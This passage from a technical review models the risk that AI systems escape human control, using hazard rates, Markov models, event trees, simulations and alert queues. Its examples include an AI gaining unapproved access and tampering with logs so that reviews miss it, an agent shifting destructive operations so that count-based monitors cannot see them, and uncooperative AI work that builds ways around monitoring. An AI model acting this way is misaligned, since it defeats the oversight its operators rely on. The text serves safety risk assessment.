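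Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, every system would still have to run for its whole service life without a pure malfunction, and nobody could prove in advance that it would. Each change in a system's abilities or deployment creates a new chance of failure. They conclude that every deployment carries risk unless someone can guarantee that the probability of a trigger is zero.

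This is a claim about hazards, but it includes no numbers. If the hazard of loss of control were a constant 0.1 per period, the probability of avoiding it would be 0.9 after one period, 0.35 after ten and 0.005 after fifty, and would approach zero in the long run.

Even if the hazard is never zero, an event is certain to happen eventually only if the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards over all periods, grows without limit (*Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior*, 2022). If the sum levels off, there is some chance that the event never happens. Statisticians sometimes call this chance the "cure fraction", a term that *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) mentions in a review of research on human lifespan.

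Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 and halves each year. The probability of never losing control is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which converges to about 0.81, so the total probability of loss of control is about 19%, however long society waits. *Survival Strategies* (2008), which considers the long-term survival of civilization, gives a shortcut for steadily falling risks by converting the endless series into an equivalent number of years at the starting risk. For a risk that halves each year, the equivalent is two years, which gives a survival probability of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

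The hazard also has to fall fast enough. If it were 0.1 in the first period, 0.1 ÷ 2 in the second, 0.1 ÷ 3 in the third and so on, it would approach zero, but the sum of the hazards would still grow without limit, so loss of control would eventually be certain. The probability would be about 53% after a thousand periods and 76% after a million, so we can infer little about the risk over the next few decades from eventual certainty.

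The disagreement is about whether the hazard always stays above some positive minimum. *Survival Strategies* concludes that long-term survival requires eliminating every constant risk, and pure malfunctions look like a constant risk. They are often unknown until they happen, and developers keep releasing new systems in which new ones can occur. The total hazard also depends on the number of deployments, so it rises by half if the risk per deployment halves while the number of deployments triples. On the other side, people learn from failures and can limit the effects of any one malfunction.

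Stix and colleagues' definition also makes a trigger sound more dangerous than most malfunctions are. Their example of a pure malfunction is a strange string of text that led the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to explain the word "distribute" when users asked what the string meant. That error would be harmless even in a system with wide permissions. The hazard of loss of control is the rate of malfunctions multiplied by the chance that a malfunction is serious enough to cause it, and that chance could be small. Their conclusion also rests partly on the precautionary principle. They recommend assuming that the outcome won't be safe because nobody can prove that it will be. This isn't evidence that the probability of loss of control is high, though it may be a sensible way to plan.

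A permanent safe exit from the state of vulnerability limits the total risk of loss of control, even if the hazard never falls. Suppose that loss of control has a constant hazard of 1% a year and that society has a 4% annual hazard of leaving the state of vulnerability permanently, for instance by taking dangerous permissions away from AI systems. The probability that loss of control ever happens is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. If society instead returned to vulnerability after each exit, each period of vulnerability would carry a 20% chance of loss of control, and the total after ten periods would be about 89%. Stix and colleagues' diagram has no path out of the state of vulnerability, although their first recommendation is to avoid entering it.

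They do allow that good safeguards might, at least in theory, keep loss of control "suspended" indefinitely. That requires either a cumulative hazard that levels off or an exit from the at-risk state. People living through it could not easily tell a loss that has not happened yet from one that never will, because both look like a long run of years without an incident.

### A benefit factor for safety controls

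*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses an absorbing Markov model to measure how much safety controls reduce the risk of catastrophe from an AI agent. Its formula, FRIESA-K, multiplies a threat's frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and potential spread, then divides the product by K, the benefit of the controls. K is the probability of catastrophe by a deadline without the controls, divided by the probability with them.

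The Markov model gives both probabilities. At any time, an agent is safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic, and people either can or cannot observe its condition. The paper counts ten states, although six conditions times two gives twelve. A generator matrix contains the hazards of moving between states, and catastrophe is absorbing.

One of the two test cases is a warehouse robot that must stop in time to avoid a collision. A corrupted sensor reading enters the robot's data and slows its calculations, so it misses a deadline and moves unsafely. Over a horizon of 0.75 seconds, the probability of catastrophe is 0.506 and K is 1.527. If 0.506 is the figure with controls, as the notation suggests, the figure without them is about 0.77. The other case is a bank's agent for loan documents, with a catastrophe probability of 0.223 and a K of 1.339 over the same horizon.

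Karim and colleagues used default values rather than measurements for the inputs, and they write that the resulting risk scores, such as 2,563,283 for the robot, are useful only for comparison. In their 5,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, the mean score was close to the calculated one, and the 95th percentile was 6,766,279. The simulations show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the score, but they don't test whether the inputs are right.

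K depends heavily on the horizon. In the invented example, people's interruptions have a K of 1.2 after one day, 4.3 after ten days and 10 in the long run, though the team never changes. A K calculated over 0.75 seconds therefore doesn't apply to a loan review that lasts an afternoon, and Karim and colleagues say the bank case covers only a short slice of the process. The horizon also affects their separate penalty for time that an agent spends in a bad state while people can't observe it. The penalty is negligible over 0.75 seconds, but it became the largest part of the score in test runs of a 12-hour hospital shift.

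K also doesn't reflect the size of the risk. Cutting the probability of catastrophe from 0.77 to 0.51 gives the same K as cutting it from 0.0077 to 0.0051, so the other factors, which people estimate, have to account for the difference. The model's constant hazards also fit the robot poorly, because a braking deadline is close to a fixed time. The invented example shows how much the result can change when a fixed time replaces a constant hazard.

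The comparison of controls may be the most useful result, though it too depends on the default inputs. Weakening response or detection raised the risk most for the robot, while detection mattered most for the bank's agent.

### Bounds on the time to detect and contain

In the invented example, the analyst always knows which stage the system is in, whereas Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, treat risk as a hidden state that a monitor has to infer. CENTRY predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how surprising the actual interaction is, and updates its estimates of the risk posed by the system's data, hardware and model. When an estimate exceeds a set budget, it restricts the part responsible. In an invented case, an assistant for doctors has a data-risk rating of 0.977 against a limit of 0.3. CENTRY restricts the assistant to approved sources, and the predicted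 rating falls to 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju prove a limit on the average time to detection after the risk rises and stays high. The limit is Δ ÷ c cycles, where a cycle is one round of observation and updating. Δ is the distance between the monitor's current estimate and the new risk level, and c measures how fast the estimate moves toward that level after a deduction for noise:

```
c = (1 − a)γ − 0.80σ
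```

Here a is how strongly the estimate persists from one cycle to the next, γ is how far the new level lies above the alarm threshold, and σ is the noise in the estimate. Suppose a = 0.5, γ = 1 and Δ = 2. The average delay is then at most about 7 cycles when σ = 0.25 and at most about 20 when σ = 0.5. When σ = 0.63, c is negative and the theorem gives no limit.

The average time from detection to containment has a similar limit, equal to the amount by which the risk exceeds its budget when the alarm sounds, divided by the net speed at which the restrictions reduce that excess. Adding the two limits gives a limit on the average time for the whole response. The guarantee for an individual incident is much weaker. The theorem guarantees detection with 95% probability only within 20 times the average limit, which is more than 130 cycles instead of 7.

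The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The detection theorem covers a single risk that follows a simple linear model with normally distributed noise, and it assumes that the monitor knows the size of the shift and uses the right value from the moment the shift happens. In practice, a monitor would have to discover most of this itself. The containment theorem assumes that restrictions work from the moment of detection, which is in doubt when an AI system resists control. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they have not tested the framework experimentally and that every guarantee depends on its stated conditions.

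Even if the conditions held, to estimate the probability of loss of control an analyst would still have to compare the limit on response time with how fast the system escalates. The same average response time is compatible with very different risks.

### Leaving a safe region before a deadline

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes an agent's risk as a point that moves continuously rather than through a few stages. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. For a trading agent, the point might combine its exposure and its leverage (how much it has borrowed), and the safe region is everything within the firm's limits. The agent also switches between benign and violating behavior according to a two-state Markov model that the monitors cannot see. When it is violating, its risk drifts steadily toward a limit.

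They limit the probability of leaving the safe region before a deadline by adding three terms:

- the chance that ordinary fluctuations carry a well-behaved agent over a limit
- the chance that the agent starts violating, multiplied by the chance that it crosses a limit before the monitors detect the violation and the controls take effect
- the chance of a sudden irreversible event, such as a payment that nobody can recall

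Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the first term is an estimate, so the sum is not a strict upper bound.

The second term depends on whether monitors detect the violation and react before the agent drifts to the limit. In the worked example, a trading agent is 2 units from its leverage limit and drifts by 0.1 units a second, so it would cross after 20 seconds. Monitors check it every 0.1 seconds. Each check gives only weak evidence, so at a strict false-alarm setting they need about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds. Reacting takes another 0.05 seconds, for a total of 3.55 seconds, well under 20. If the monitors checked only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes. With these inputs, the average response is faster than the drift only if the monitors check at least every 0.57 seconds. In practice the margin has to be wider, because the agent's path is random and it sometimes crosses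 early.

The theory also covers violations that no monitor can detect. If every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations but none records their targets, the agent could move those operations from a scratch copy to the main code without changing the count, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not reveal the move.

The probability that an irreversible event occurs within a given time is 1 − e^(−hazard × time), so a hazard of 1% a year gives about 9.5% over ten years. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot lower this probability and that only prevention can, such as removing the agent's ability to make payments. They also count a mandatory delay before a payment becomes final as prevention, because it gives people time to act.

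This conclusion follows from assuming that the event takes no time and that nothing people do while the agent is running affects the event's hazard. That assumption fits a payment that comes without warning, but not an escalation whose earlier stages give people a chance to stop the system before it can do anything irreversible. In stage 2 of the invented example, the hazard of loss of control is 0.1 a day. If that hazard continued for ten days whatever people did, the probability of loss would be 63%. Because people can interrupt stage 2, the probability from that stage is 25%. From the start it is 10%, because they can also interrupt stage 1.

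Nagaraj and Lee chose all their parameters for illustration. Their simulations match the formula for leaving the safe region to within 0.8% and the predicted growth of the detection delay to within 2%. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the model describes real agents. The hazards of rare events are the hardest inputs to obtain, since a firm may have seen one such event or none. Some of these inputs may be easier to measure per attempt than per day, and *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) models escape and stopping per attempt.

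## Dynamic event trees

In a dynamic event tree, the analyst uses a simulator to generate some of what a semi-Markov model requires them to specify in advance, namely which states exist and how long the system stays in each. The simulator runs forward from the starting event and branches whenever more than one thing could happen next, so the timing of each event affects everything after it. Nuclear engineers have developed the method since the 1980s. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dynamic event tree of AI loss of control.

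### How a simulation grows a tree

Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues (2013) demonstrate the method in *RAVEN* on a simplified model of a nuclear plant that has lost grid power and its backup generators. RAVEN, software from Idaho National Laboratory, controls a physics simulator that calculates how quickly the core heats up once the pumps stop. Meanwhile, repair teams in the model try to restore power through the generators, a switchyard or the main grid line. The plant fails if the metal cladding around the fuel gets hot enough to break, and survives if cooling returns first.

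The simulation begins as a single run. When it reaches a point where several things could happen, the software saves the state of the plant, starts a new run for each possibility and assigns each run a probability. Each new run continues from the saved temperatures, damage and elapsed time, so a valve that sticks an hour into the accident does so in a plant that is already hot.

The analyst writes the rules for when a run splits. In RAVEN, a rule can split the run at a set time, when the plant needs a component such as a relief valve, or when a quantity such as pipe pressure crosses a threshold.

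Thresholds also turn a continuous uncertainty into a few branches. In the blackout, repairing the first generator takes less than 544 seconds with probability 0.1 and less than 632 seconds with probability 0.2. (The times are short because Alfonsi and colleagues sped up the accident.) After 544 seconds of repair, the run splits into a branch where the generator works, with probability 0.1, and one where the repair continues, with probability 0.9. At 632 seconds the second branch splits again, and the generator works with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11. In the tree, a repair can end only at a threshold, so accuracy depends on how closely the analyst spaces the thresholds.

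Alfonsi and colleagues set nine thresholds for each of the four quantities that determine when power returns, and 24 for the temperature at which the cladding fails. Simulating every combination separately would take 250,000 runs. The tree needed 593 branches, which formed 290 complete histories, because histories share their early stages and a branch ends as soon as the plant fails or recovers.

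Some programs also drop unlikely branches. Nejad, Parhizkar and Mosleh (2021), in *Simulation Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SIMPRA)*, describe software that follows one branch to its end, returns to the last saved split and takes the next branch. It abandons any branch whose probability falls below a limit the analyst chooses, and adds up the dropped probability so the analyst can see how much is missing.

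### The invented example, day by day

Suppose the AI system escalates on fixed days. It gains a foothold on day 5, and people lose control on day 15 unless they have stopped it by then. Staff review the logs on days 3, 7 and 12, and each review detects the problem with probability 0.6. Once the problem is detected, the response takes 1 day with probability 0.7 or 6 days with probability 0.3, perhaps because the one person who can revoke the system's access is away. The simulator here is only a calendar with two branching rules, one for reviews and one for responses.

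```
Day 3 review
|
|-- notices (0.6)
|   |-- 1-day response (0.7) --------> stopped on day 4     0.420
|   `-- 6-day response (0.3) --------> stopped on day 9     0.180
|
`-- misses (0.4)
    |
    Day 7 review
    |
    |-- notices (0.6)
    |   |-- 1-day response (0.7) ----> stopped on day 8     0.168
    |   `-- 6-day response (0.3) ----> stopped on day 13    0.072
    |
    `-- misses (0.4)
        |
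        Day 12 review
        |
        |-- notices (0.6)
        |   |-- 1-day response (0.7) -> stopped on day 13   0.067
        |   `-- 6-day response (0.3) -> loss of control     0.029
        |
        `-- misses (0.4) -------------> loss of control     0.064
```

Two of the seven branches end in loss of control, with a total probability of 0.093. In one, all three reviews miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. In the other, which has a probability of 0.029, the last review works but people would not finish responding until day 18, three days too late. If a deputy could always revoke access within 2 days, this second branch would disappear and the risk would fall to 0.064, even though the reviews would be no better at detecting problems.

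The tree can also let one event change the probability of later ones. Suppose the foothold gives the system some control over the logs, so that the reviews on days 7 and 12 each have only a 0.4 probability of detection. The probability that all three reviews miss is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The late response still has a probability of 0.029, so the total rises to 0.173. Both totals assume that a miss in one review does not make a miss in the next more likely, which is doubtful when the same people read the same logs.

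The system's speed matters more here than in the Markov model. If the system were twice as fast, it would have its foothold by day 2.5 and people would lose control on day 7.5. Even with the original notice probability of 0.6, people could then stop it only by noticing on day 3 and responding within a day, which has a probability of 0.42, so the probability of loss of control would be 0.58. In the Markov model, where people could notice at any moment instead of waiting for the next review, doubling the speed raised the risk only from 0.10 to 0.23.

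### The codes

The first program to generate dynamic event trees was DYLAM, which Amendola and Reina published in 1984 for the Commission of the European Communities. It split the simulation at time intervals the user chose, followed each branch, and added up the probabilities of those that ended badly. *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Parhizkar, 2022), a review of the field, states that DYLAM underestimates the probability of failure because it drops unlikely branches, and that it ignores dependence between component failures.

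Acosta and Siu developed DETAM, which added the control room crew to dynamic event trees, at MIT in *Dynamic event tree analysis method (DETAM) for accident sequence analysis*. In their 1993 journal paper, *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, the branches depend on what the crew thinks is happening, what it plans to do and how good it is, as well as on the hardware. Their test case is a burst steam generator tube, which a crew could mistake for a small leak of reactor coolant. Abdelnaeem uses the same case in *Simulation-Based Probabilistic Reliability Techniques for Complex Nuclear Safety Systems* to explain that the tree branches on a decision only when the operator reaches it. A slow crew can therefore face the same choice as a fast one, but with the plant in worse condition.

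Later programs extended the method in different ways. ADS-IDAC simulates a control-room crew of a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant. MCDET, from the German reactor safety organization GRS, draws values for continuous quantities at random and builds a whole tree for each draw. *Results of an IDPSA* (Kloos and Peschke, 2018) used it to study whether heat could burst a steam generator tube during a high-pressure accident, with tube wear as one of the uncertain quantities. ADAPT runs existing accident simulators, such as the severe-accident code MELCOR, and builds a tree from their output. RAVEN can run the same simulator with either random sampling or a dynamic event tree.

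Dynamic trees have nevertheless not replaced conventional ones. Siu's later opinion paper on dynamic methods has the subtitle "Not If But When?"

### Dynamic and conventional results compared

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used dynamic event trees to study pipe breaks 2 to 8 inches wide at Zion, a decommissioned US nuclear plant. The institute's *Dynamic Methods in PSA* explains why timing is important for breaks of this size. A larger break loses coolant faster, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, and the low-pressure pumps can start refilling the reactor only after the pressure has dropped.

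Conventional analysts usually represent a whole range of pipe break sizes with one demanding case. At the Zion nuclear plant, choosing a 6-inch break instead of a 7-inch break changed the estimated frequency of core damage by a factor of ten.

Karanki and Dang (2016), in *Quantification of Dynamic Event Trees*, compared a conventional model with a dynamic event tree. According to PSI, the conventional model gave a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, five times the dynamic tree's 6 × 10⁻⁷. Karanki and Dang built the conventional model from the dynamic simulations, so the gap shows how much its simplifications raised the estimate. The conventional model also ranked larger breaks as the most dangerous, while in the dynamic tree core damage was about equally likely after a break of any size.

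Amirsoltani, Pirouzmand and Nematollahi (2022), in *A comparison of static and dynamic event tree analyses for SBO accident*, found a smaller difference in the same direction for a blackout at a Russian-designed VVER-1000 reactor. Their dynamic tree, with 3,170 scenarios, gave 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ a year, while the conventional tree, with 33 scenarios, gave 3.61 × 10⁻⁶.

Dynamic event trees can give higher or lower risk estimates than conventional ones. The estimates in the two nuclear studies fell because nuclear analysts fill the gaps in a conventional tree with pessimistic assumptions, and a simulation can replace some of them. In the invented example, an analyst who counts only missed reviews leaves out late responses and underestimates the risk. An analyst of AI risk who ignores timing has no margin of safety unless they add one. Both nuclear studies show that treating time differently changes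 the estimate. They don't show which estimate is right, because real accidents are far too rare to check the numbers against.

*Dynamic and Classical PRA* (Mandelli, Ma and Smith, 2015) describes a pessimistic assumption in a conventional event tree for a blackout. The tree did not count on operators pumping in water from the fire system after the high-pressure pumps failed, because it assumed they would not have time. In a simulation, whether they have time depends on the sequence of events.

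In the same tree, the probability that grid power is still out is 0.863 after 30 minutes and 0.020 after 12 hours. The analyst chooses in advance which deadline applies to each sequence. If the owner runs the reactor at higher power, a simulator calculates the new deadlines from the physics, which Mandelli and colleagues consider a main reason to accept the extra work.

### Too many branches

Ten checks with two possible results each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, and twenty can produce more than a million. The tree in the invented example grows more slowly because the reviews stop mattering once someone notices. Three reviews give seven branches, and ten would give 21. But if an agent might or might not copy a password at each of ten points, and carries on either way, the tree has 1,024 branches.

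The simplest remedy is the probability cut-off, but it can drop branches that matter to the estimate. If all ten checks are fifty-fifty, each branch has a probability of about 0.00098, and a cut-off of 0.001 drops them all. Alfonsi and colleagues warn about this bias, and RAVEN doesn't let users enter a cut-off directly. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.05 would remove only the late response, and the estimate would fall from 0.093 to 0.064. If the software recorded the dropped 0.029, as Nejad and colleagues recommend, the analyst would at least know that the risk lies between 0.064 and 0.093.

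Grouping merges branches that have reached the same situation at the same time. After the day 12 review, two branches in the example are waiting for a response that will arrive on day 13. One began with a slow response to the day 7 review and the other with a quick response to the day 12 review. They are now identical in the model, so the software can continue them as one branch with probability 0.139. In the case with ten checks, if only the number of copied passwords matters, the 1,024 branches reduce to 11 groups. The analyst has to be right that the grouped branches are alike. Merging a system that has altered the logs with one that has not would hide why the risk rose to 0.173.

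The analyst can also write rules that limit branching, for example by splitting a run only when someone has to act. Another approach is to work backward from the unwanted outcome. *The Backtracking Process Algorithm* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018) divides the possible conditions of an autonomous vehicle into cells, simulates a short step forward from each one, and then traces back through the cells that lead to the unwanted outcome. This avoids most of the harmless paths, but the method still needs a cut-off.

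Simulating a random sample of branches instead of all of them introduces sampling error. In SIMPRA, a planner uses engineers' knowledge of the system to direct more runs toward important or uncertain scenarios. This helps only if the engineers already know roughly which scenarios are dangerous.

### The missing simulator

The biggest obstacle to applying dynamic event trees to AI is that they require a system that can be simulated. Reactor codes calculate temperatures and pressures from known physics, and Hejase and colleagues could use a vehicle's equations of motion. Nejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the model would reproduce the behavior of the real system.

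For loss of control, the simulator would have to represent the AI system, the people who oversee it and everything it can affect. Even the small case Carlucci and colleagues studied has three interacting parts: a coding agent, the software engineer directing it, and the company's safety and security staff. Nobody has a model that can calculate how all three would behave in a situation new to all of them.

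Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, add that methods built for fairly static, closed systems handle feedback badly. For example, AI systems can change how attackers work, which leads defenders to change their countermeasures. If one inch of pipe can change a reactor estimate tenfold, a mistaken rule about an AI system could make the result meaningless.

Simulating a language model does not require a theory of it, which answers part of the objection. Researchers can run the model itself, save a partial output and continue it many times. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model produces a rare harmful response to a given prompt.

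Suppose the method starts with 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, the model's internal activity suggests that two of them are heading toward the harmful result. The method groups responses by this signal and continues the same number from each group, here 50. The two suspicious responses become 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 draws from the other 98 have a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the suspicious copies end in the harmful result and no other responses do, the estimated probability of that result is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Ordinary sampling with 100 responses could not give any estimate between 0 and 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the responses are grouped, although a poor grouping makes it less precise.

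This is close to a dynamic event tree with grouping and sampling, but it covers one model answering one prompt and measures time in words instead of days. An agent takes many steps, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call the space of possible action sequences "combinatorially vast". They alter a model's weights so that a rare event happens more often, then correct for the change. Their method handled events as rare as one in a billion, but only on models that are small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

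Both methods measure only the randomness in the AI's own behavior. To branch a whole agent, researchers would also have to copy its files, accounts and messages at every split. They can do this in a sealed test environment, but they can't copy a customer or a security team. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that AI systems may recognize when they are being tested, in which case a branch in a test environment may not match what would happen outside.

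Simple rules could simulate the people and the surroundings. *DynaWeave* (2026) presents a test environment for agents in which each simulated action has a duration and outside events are triggered at set times or after particular actions. For example, once an agent has confirmed that a hotel room is free, another guest may book it. These triggers work much like RAVEN's branching rules.

Some findings about agents are also simple enough to write as a rule. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* reports that, across 1,800 runs, agents crossed a boundary only when both their constraints had weakened and the environment gave them an opportunity. Nuclear engineers accept similar approximations. ADS-IDAC simulates a crew using a theory of how people think rather than physics, but its crews follow written emergency procedures in a familiar control room.

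Simple rules cannot reveal a sequence that nobody thought of. In a reactor simulation, the physics determines how hot the core will be when a pump fails, so the analyst may learn something new. In the invented example, the notice probability fell to 0.4 after the foothold only because that number was an input. A simulator of the system and its logs might have shown that the foothold interferes with the reviews, and by how much.

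Recorded runs could provide some of the missing numbers. *Concept* (2024) proposes logging the behavior of AI-controlled robots, identifying the skills they use, and automatically building a risk model from the results. The proposal mainly covers hardware failures, and its extension to software was in progress.

For loss of control, the records would help most with the early stages, for example in estimating how long agents take to find a password, because those stages happen often enough to measure. They would contain few or no sequences that reached the final stage. They would also show only what an agent did under the conditions at the time. If nobody revoked the agent's access on day 4, the records can't show whether it would have found another way in.

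A dynamic event tree built from hand-written rules is still useful for comparing safeguards. In the invented example, a deputy who can revoke access within 2 days lowers the risk whatever the reviews' chance of noticing, provided it is neither 0 nor 100%. The size of the reduction depends on the invented numbers. It is 0.029 in both versions of the tree, but would be 0.058 if the usual person were away 60% of the time instead of 30%.

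## Discrete-event simulation and models with feedback

A discrete-event simulation follows one possible history at a time instead of generating every branch as a dynamic event tree does. Wherever several things could happen, the software draws one at random and continues. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and counts the histories that end in loss of control.

### One run, step by step

The software keeps a clock, the current state of the system, and a list of scheduled events with their times. Each run goes like this:

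1. Set the clock to zero, put the system in its starting state and schedule the first events, drawing random times where the model calls for them.
2. Take the earliest event on the list and move the clock straight to it.
3. Update the state.
4. Cancel any scheduled events that can no longer happen, and schedule any new ones that now can.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run reaches an end state or a deadline.

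In the version of the invented example with a single response clock, the clock starts when the system gains unapproved access, keeps running if the system reaches stage 2, and runs out after exactly 3⅓ days, when the team stops the system. Escalation still has a constant hazard, 0.2 a day in stage 1 and 0.1 a day in stage 2. To draw a time from a constant hazard, the software picks a random number between 0 and 1, takes its natural logarithm and divides by minus the hazard. In stage 1, a pick of 0.657 gives an escalation on day 2.1.

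Three runs might look like this:

| Run | Reaches stage 2 | Loss of control scheduled for | What happens first | Event cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 2.1 | Day 8.5 | Team responds on day 3.33 | Loss of control |
| B | Day 0.9 | Day 2.7 | Loss of control on day 2.7 | Response |
| C | Due on day 7.2 | Not scheduled | Team responds on day 3.33 | Escalation to stage 2 |

The exact probability of loss of control is (1 − e^(−1/3))² ≈ 0.080. An estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.003, so it will usually fall between 0.075 and 0.086. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

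A simulation is unnecessary when a one-line formula gives the answer. But an analyst could add weekly log reviews, a night shift and relapses to the simulation with a few more rules, whereas adding them to the formula would soon make it unmanageable. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures and repairs in AI computing clusters, uses discrete-event simulation because the method can handle complex distributions and doesn't need Markov or independence assumptions.

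As with the bowtie model, more runs reduce only the sampling error. Ozer and colleagues ran their simulation 100,000 times, which is enough to estimate their 2.5% figure for weak controls to within about 0.1 percentage points. But their results still depend on the control strengths they chose, which average 0.29 for a weak control and about 0.8 for a strong one on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A risk-assessment tool built this way

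*EMRALD, Dynamic PRA for the Traditional Modeler* (Prescott, Smith and Vang, 2018) describes a discrete-event tool from Idaho National Laboratory, which also makes RAVEN. Analysts build an EMRALD model from diagrams that resemble the ones they already use. Each component has a diagram of its possible states, such as standby, running and failed. Fault-tree logic combines the components into systems, and a plant diagram serves as the event tree.

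Events in EMRALD are either timed or conditional. A timed event happens at a set or randomly drawn time, and a conditional event happens when something becomes true, such as a temperature passing a limit. Prescott, in slides also titled *EMRALD, Dynamic PRA for the Traditional Modeler*, describes the simulation loop. When the model enters a new state, the software carries out that state's immediate actions and lists its events. It then acts on any condition that holds, and jumps to the next timed event only when none does. If a run ends in an outcome the analyst marked as important, the software records which components failed and when.

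In one exercise from Prescott's *Event Modeling Risk Assessment using Linked Diagrams (EMRALD) Training* (2026), large storms strike 0.7 times a year and each has a 5% chance of tripping a breaker. The operator walks to the panel (about 5 minutes), flips the breaker (exactly 2 minutes) and walks over to reset the system (about 5 minutes). The system fails if these steps take more than 15 minutes in total. If each walk has a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the operator is late 14% of the time, and the system fails about once in 200 years.

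An analyst who gave each walk its own 6.5-minute limit would put the chance of failure at 40%, because time saved on one walk would no longer help with the other. Prescott and colleagues list accounting for spare time that carries over as an advantage of dynamic methods.

EMRALD's results have differed greatly from conventional ones. In a study of an earthquake that breaks pipes and floods a nuclear plant, Prescott reports that the pipe failures increased the frequency of one blackout sequence by 36.3% in a conservative conventional calculation. When EMRALD was connected to simulations of the flooding, the increase was 0.052%. As with the dynamic event trees, the lower number isn't necessarily more accurate, but most of the 36.3% evidently came from the conservative assumptions.

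Prescott advises against using EMRALD for events with a probability below one in a million and recommends conventional methods for them.

### The cost of rare outcomes

The advice follows from arithmetic. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give the number of runs that ordinary simulation needs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε:

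```
runs ≈ (1 − p) / (ε² p)
```

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. With 10,000 runs, the analyst would almost certainly see no events and could conclude only that the probability is probably below 0.03%.

Splitting methods concentrate computation on the runs that get closer to the rare outcome. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes a basic version. In the invented example, about 487 of 1,000 runs will reach stage 2 before the team responds. Continuing each of these as 10 copies with fresh random draws gives 4,870 copies, of which about 804 will end in loss of control. The estimated probability of loss of control is therefore 804 ÷ (1,000 × 10) ≈ 0.080. Each copy must inherit the original run's clock as well as its stage, because a run that entered stage 2 on day 3 has only eight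 hours left.

This saves little with only two stages. But a one-in-a-million outcome might consist of six steps that each succeed one time in ten, and a simulation can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of runs. Bréhier and colleagues analyze an adaptive version that repeatedly discards the runs that have made the least progress and replaces them with new runs that start from the level the discarded ones had reached. They prove that its estimate is right on average. In the ideal case, it needs about ((ln p)² − ln p) ÷ ε² draws, or about 20,000 instead of 100 million for the same event and accuracy.

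The ideal case assumes that the software can restart a run exactly from any level of progress, which Bréhier and colleagues call a severe limitation in practice. Splitting also needs a measure of progress. Stages provide one for a gradual escalation, but not for a sudden loss of control without warning. For language models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) bases this measure on the model's internal activity, and its method returned an estimate of zero less often than the alternatives.

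### When alerts have to wait

So far the team in the invented example has had nothing else to do. Suppose instead that alerts of all kinds arrive at random, 0.2 a day on average, and that the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival. The time to clear each alert, once work on it starts, is also random, with a constant hazard of 0.3 a day. The team still works on each alert for 3⅓ days on average, but the average time from arrival to clearance is 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2) = 10 days, because the average alert waits 6⅔ days before the team starts on it.

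If the unapproved access triggers an alert at once, and the team deals with it in turn, the probability of loss of control rises from 0.10 to 0.33. The average delay also grows quickly as the team nears its capacity, reaching 20 days at 0.25 alerts a day. Doubling the staff by adding a second team to the same queue would cut the original 10-day average by more than half, to 3.75 days.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models the actions an agent must refer to a person as this kind of queue. If referrals arrive faster than staff can clear them, the queue grows without limit. Even a stable queue is useless if the expected wait is longer than the time in which people could still reverse the action. SARC therefore requires the system to refuse an action by default when nobody can review it in time. This solves the problem for actions referred for approval, but not when an AI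 escalates without requesting approval.

Average work time per alert can also be misleading. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that uses AI assistance, which shortens most tasks but occasionally leaves an error that takes a long time to fix. If nine in ten alerts now take one day of work and the tenth takes 21, the average work per alert falls from 3⅓ days to 3. But the average time to clear an alert, including waiting, rises from 10 days to just over 14 because other alerts wait behind the slow ones.

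In these queues the team works equally well however many alerts it gets. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption. Its reviewers tire, so each extra alert makes them less reliable for the next, and sending them every action is less safe than sending them fewer. An analyst can include this feedback in a discrete-event simulation by letting one event change the hazard of another, so that each alert raises the chance that a later bad action gets through.

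### A contest between monitoring and evasion

Other models describe feedback with equations for quantities that change smoothly. EleutherAI, an AI research group, published one in 2026, designed mainly by David Johnston. It models the work AI systems do to build the next generation of AI, and divides that work into cooperative and uncooperative. Uncooperative work is work that better audits in the future would flag as misbehavior and that tends to produce successors that also work uncooperatively. People and cooperative systems build monitoring, while uncooperative systems build ways around it.

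Here u is the uncooperative share of AI labor, c = 1 − u is the cooperative share, and h is human labor relative to AI labor.

```
u'  = γ (Fu/F − u)
L   = kc·c + kh·h
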